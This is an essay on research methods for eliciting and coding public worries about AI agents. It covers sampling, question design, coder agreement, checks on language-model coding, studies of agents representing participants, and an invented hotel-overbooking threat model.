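Hearing a worry once may not be enough, because the person could have misspoken or been joking. Fugard and Potts (2015), in *Supporting thinking on sample sizes for thematic analyses*, offer a tool for calculating how many people a study needs to hear it several times. If 10% of people would mention a theme, a study needs 29 people for an 80% chance of hearing it at least twice. Braun and Clarke (2016), in *(Mis)conceptualising themes, thematic analysis, and other problems*, object that such calculations bring a quantitative logic into research that is meant to be exploratory, and they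 fear that funders and reviewers will use the tool to judge studies. Their objection is convincing for broad themes such as "loss of dignity", which an analyst partly constructs while reading, but less convincing for a specific worry such as who pays for a wrong ticket, which a person either mentions or doesn't.

The formula also assumes that one person's decision to speak doesn't affect anyone else's, which is often false in a group discussion. If the first speaker laughs at a worry, others who share it may keep quiet, and in the British focus groups most people at first said they had no significant concerns. In an extreme case, the moderator's introduction might be equally likely to encourage all 40 people to speak or to discourage them all. On average, half of those with the worry would still speak up, but the chance of hearing it would be about 44%, half the 87% chance if everyone with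 the worry spoke.

Groups also make counts unreliable. Once one person has described a surprise bill, five others may agree, and the researcher has something closer to one observation than six. But one participant's story can also remind another of something they would not have thought of alone, which raises *q*. Recruiting people through their friends also makes counts less reliable, because friends tend to have similar experiences.

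Choosing people who are likely to know about a harm can be more effective than enlarging the sample. If half of hotel clerks hold a worry and half of those voice it, asking five clerks gives a 76% chance of hearing it, compared with 64% for 40 members of the public. In van Rijnsoever's simulations, choosing sources for the new information they were likely to add was much more efficient than random sampling when most ideas were rare. But it produced fewer repeated mentions that could confirm a finding. Five clerks also can't show how common a worry is among the public.

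### From an open question to a briefing

The first question should be open because a list changes the answers. After the 2008 US presidential election, pollsters asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. According to Pew guidance reprinted as *Pew Question And Survey Design Article 1 New York School Resources* (2025), 58% chose the economy when it was on a list, but only 35% named it in their own words. Ferrario and Stantcheva add in *Eliciting People's First-Order Concerns* that an open question can't omit a relevant option.

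An "anything else?" box at the end of a list of risks is a poor way to find worries the list omits. In *Fault trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people diagrams of reasons a car might not start. People were quite insensitive to what the researchers had left out. Someone who has just read ten plausible risks of AI agents may likewise feel that the list is complete.

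A weakness of open questions is that people skip them. The quality of the answers also varies widely, according to Pew Research Center's *Nonresponse rates on open-ended survey questions vary by demographic group, other factors*. Someone who leaves a blank may still have worries, so if one group leaves more blanks than another, the results will underrepresent its concerns. Letting people answer aloud should help those who find writing difficult.

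Interviewers should also ask "What else?" until the person runs out of answers. Weller and colleagues analysed 28 sets of interviews in which people listed everything they could think of on a subject, such as kinds of fruit or scary things. Ten people who listed everything produced 95% of the most salient items, meaning those that many people mention, while ten people limited to three answers each produced only 53%. Continuing to ask is probably even more important for finding neglected worries, since few people may mention them.

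Scenarios come next, because people can recognise a problem that they didn't think of unprompted. Li and colleagues based many of their chatbot scenarios on real incidents, which kept the scenarios realistic but limited what they could cover. The scenarios left out AI's use of resources because this problem doesn't tend to appear in a single incident. Some scenarios about agents should therefore last for months, such as a year of small charges for checks that nobody requested. Some should also cast the participant as a bystander.

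Participants should answer privately at least once, preferably before any discussion. *Cancer patients' experiences with immune checkpoint modulators* notes that groups can prompt new ideas but may deter some people from sharing their views. *Revealing barriers and facilitators to use a new genetic test* compared three methods of finding out what would encourage people to use such a test or discourage them from using it.

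| Method | Different items found | Items per participant |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 29 | 1.9 |
| Focus groups | 30 | 0.9 |
| Questionnaires | 21 | 0.7 |

Interviews and focus groups produced almost the same number of items, but not all the same ones, so the researchers needed both methods to find every item. All three methods also produced items that a search of the published literature had missed. Other comparisons differ on which method is better. *Participatory methods used in the evaluation of medical devices* found that interviews produced more themes than focus groups, though some of the studies it reviews found little difference. Researchers who combine methods should use the same neutral wording in each.

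The briefing comes last because it can plant an idea as well as correct a mistake. Afterwards, participants should restate each worry and explain what changed their mind, if anything did. "I learned that the agent never sees my card number" is a good reason to drop a worry, but "the expert didn't seem concerned" is not. Someone other than a sponsor should choose the briefing's topics, since a sponsor can use that choice to influence what participants think about without writing anything false. Asking a second group the same questions twice without a briefing also helps show whether answers change anyway.

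### How to measure agreement between coders

Coding means assigning passages to defined categories so that researchers can count and compare them. Two people should do this separately, because one person can easily read a favourite theory into an ambiguous answer. A second coder also catches worries the first one misses. If each notices 70% of the rare worries and their misses are independent, together they will notice 91%.

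The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of answers that both coders labeled the same way, but it can be misleading for rare worries. Suppose two coders each label ten of 200 answers as being about accountability.

| | Coder B: accountability | Coder B: something else |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: accountability | 5 | 5 |
| Coder A: something else | 5 | 185 |

They agree on 190 of the 200 answers, or 95%. But they would often agree by chance, simply because both use the label so rarely. If each applied it at random to 5% of the answers, they would agree on

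(0.05 × 0.05) + (0.95 × 0.95) = 90.5%

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the coders achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Many researchers want at least 0.6 or 0.8, though these thresholds are only conventions. The 0.47 here reflects a real problem, since the coders agreed on only five of the 15 answers that either of them labelled accountability. Researchers should report kappa for each category, because an average across categories could hide a problem like this.

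Two coders can reach a high kappa and still be wrong, because if they learned the same list of categories, both may file a worry about consent under privacy every time. When the aim is to find neglected risks, they should calculate kappa first and then discuss every disagreement, because an answer that is hard to classify may fall outside the categories.

Coding by a language model needs further checks. In the OpenClaw study, Ma and colleagues had people check the model's labels and reported agreement between the checkers, with kappas of 0.80 to 0.98, which would normally be excellent. But the checkers had seen the model's labels first, and the researchers used the same 400 posts to refine the coding rules. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't estimate the model's error rate across all the posts.

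A better check would have people label a new random sample before seeing the model's labels. The sample should include material the model rejected as irrelevant, plus extra examples from the rare categories. Researchers should also run the model again with the definitions reworded or the categories in a different order, and read the answers whose labels change. The model should be able to reply that no category fits and quote the passage, and a person should read every such passage. Using a second language model instead of a human coder saves time, but the two models may make the same mistakes.

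### From codes to tested threat models

The researcher should next compare each code with the entries in at least two taxonomies, such as the MIT Repository's categories and OWASP's security list, and note whether each matching entry covers the whole route to harm, part of it, or only a related subject. When other researchers matched forum posts to a catalogue of software weaknesses, they classified a complaint about messages sent without permission as an access control problem and lost the part about consent. A column for what each entry leaves out would have preserved the concern about consent.

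The number of matching entries on expert lists does not show how seriously experts take a worry. In *Fault trees*, people thought a cause was more important when the diagram split it into two branches. Security could likewise seem to dominate agent risks partly because OWASP divides it into many entries, while a broad category such as overreliance counts only once.

The researcher then writes each worry as a threat model and shows it to the people who raised it, so they can point out where the researcher's additions changed the meaning. If a participant says the threat model isn't what they meant but is worse, the researcher should record it as a new worry.

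Experts should judge separately whether the harm could happen and whether anyone already deals with it. For the second question, they should name the expert-list entry that covers the harm, the test that measures it and the party responsible for it. A worry can then turn out to be missing from the lists, low-ranked or unmeasured, or not neglected. Experts may judge an idea more harshly if they know it came from the public, so it would be sensible to mix the threat models with others from published lists and hide the source of each.

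The last check is whether the harm has happened. Incident databases are a good place to look for cases of deleted files or stolen money, while complaints, refund records and activity logs are better for small charges or lost skills. Researchers should decide before searching what would count against the worry. Otherwise they can take any incident as confirmation and explain any lack of incidents as under-reporting.

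### Can AI agents stand in for participants?

All this takes time, and researchers have begun to test whether AI agents could take part on people's behalf. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested three ways for 746 Americans to help divide a budget for AI safety. In one, an agent interviewed the participant and then represented them in a discussion with other agents. In another, participants themselves joined a discussion with four AI agents. In the third, an AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the policy alone.

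On a scale from 1 to 10, average satisfaction was 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for being represented by an agent and 6.1 for the single AI system. By that measure, representation closed a little over half of the gap between the single system and direct participation. The study's headline figures, 68% of the gap in satisfaction and 82% of the gap in fairness, come from longer questionnaires. None of the three versions included discussion with other people, so the study can't show how being represented by an agent compares with taking part in a citizens' assembly.

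The budgeting exercise also wasn't designed to find new worries. Each of the six topics had four priorities, and participants decided how to split the money between them. For privacy, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. A participant who feared having to pay for an agent's mistake could mention it in the interview or a comment, but couldn't allocate any of the budget to it.

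In nearly 6,000 discussions that agents held on behalf of simulated people, Anthis and colleagues found that agents instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less had more influence. They measured influence by how closely the final budget matched what the simulated person wanted, scored as 100 minus half the sum of the differences. If someone wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group chose 25 for each, the match would be 80. If the same is true of real participants, the apparent importance of a worry would depend partly on how well the person who holds it can prompt an agent. About 80% of the participants were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate such a system.

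An earlier part of the study did allow new ideas. AI agents representing people held 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of agents. One of their proposals was to protect agents that report on other agents, as the law protects human whistleblowers. But the people were simulated too, so such ideas came from language models and aren't lay worries, though experts may find them useful.

In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) studied a public website where agents deliberate for real users. Each agent interviews its user and saves notes, then joins new debates by itself and writes an opinion for the user from those notes. Opinions within a debate were more alike when agents wrote them by themselves (similarity score 0.745) than when they wrote them after interviewing users on the topic (0.649). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions opened with "Technical safety governance is". Longer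 notes about the user didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people willing to be interviewed may already have had more varied views. Still, agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, produced equally similar opinions (0.747). Low and colleagues think the language models' tendencies may be replacing what the agents know about their users.

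Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site's own system, only eight had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied with what their agents submitted, or may not have checked it.

An agent can represent an opinion its user has already expressed, and the people in the budget study generally thought their agents did this accurately. But a new worry often starts with an experience the person has not yet described to anyone, so the agent has no record of it. If the agent fills the gap with what a language model would typically write on the subject, it is unlikely to identify a danger that everyone else has missed. Forty agents that write alike also can't count as 40 independent people in the sampling formula.

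AI stand-ins are more useful before the research begins. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated respondents to check whether different groups would understand a question the same way. It distinguishes this from replacing people in interviews, where what a person says is the finding. *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026) describes simulated people researchers can practise interviewing. AI could also interview real people, since Habermolt's opinions varied most when the agent had first asked its user about the topic.

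### An invented worry, from first answer to test

In this invented example, a researcher recruits 40 members of the public and ten hotel workers, including the night clerk at a small hotel in Lisbon, who has never used an agent. The researcher asks her what, if anything, worries her about software that acts for other people. She writes, "We're full, and then we're empty."

The clerk then reads a scenario about a traveller who tells an agent to find a room for a week in May. The traveller hasn't settled the dates, so the agent reserves refundable rooms at four hotels and cancels three of them the night before. She thinks this could explain her hotel's late cancellations. In the group discussion, a hotel manager says that cancellations are part of the business, and the clerk says no more. But in a private answer she writes that her hotel now takes more bookings than it has rooms, and that twice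 in the past month she has had to turn away a guest who arrived at midnight with a valid reservation.

The briefing explains how agents make reservations and how hotels set their cancellation terms. The clerk had suspected that the companies behind the agents earned money from cancellations, but she drops this idea when she learns that her hotel pays no commission on cancelled bookings. She still worries about the guests. She adds that if hotels start charging deposits to protect themselves, people who have never used an agent will pay them too.

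One coder labels her answers "lost income" and the other "unreliable service". After discussing the difference, they create a new code for agents that reserve things their users may not need. They reread the other 49 people's answers and find one more example, from a man who couldn't get in to see a dentist and later saw that half the morning's appointments had gone unused.

The closest entry in the MIT Repository is multi-agent risks, since one agent holding four hotel rooms does little damage but thousands doing so could do a lot. OWASP's list has no clear match, because nobody has attacked the agents and they haven't malfunctioned. Neither list covers who bears the loss. In the first draft, the researcher names the hotel, but the clerk corrects this to the guest.

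| Field | Threat model after the clerk's correction |
|---|---|
| What is at risk | A room that a guest has already booked |
| From whom or what | Other travellers' agents, which follow their instructions |
| By which steps | Agents reserve several refundable rooms and cancel late; the hotel overbooks to protect its income; one night, fewer guests cancel than it expected |
| Who bears the loss | The guest whom the hotel turns away |

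An expert on multi-agent systems says the general problem is well known but can't name a test for this version of it. A specialist in hotel pricing points out that people also book several rooms and cancel, and asks whether agents do it more often.

The incident databases contain no such cases. At the clerk's hotel, cancellations within two days of arrival rose from 8% to 13% of bookings in a year. But the hotel can't tell which bookings came from agents, because the agents don't identify themselves. The researcher therefore records the threat model as unmeasured and proposes testing it by giving several agents the same vague request for a week in May and counting the rooms each one reserves.
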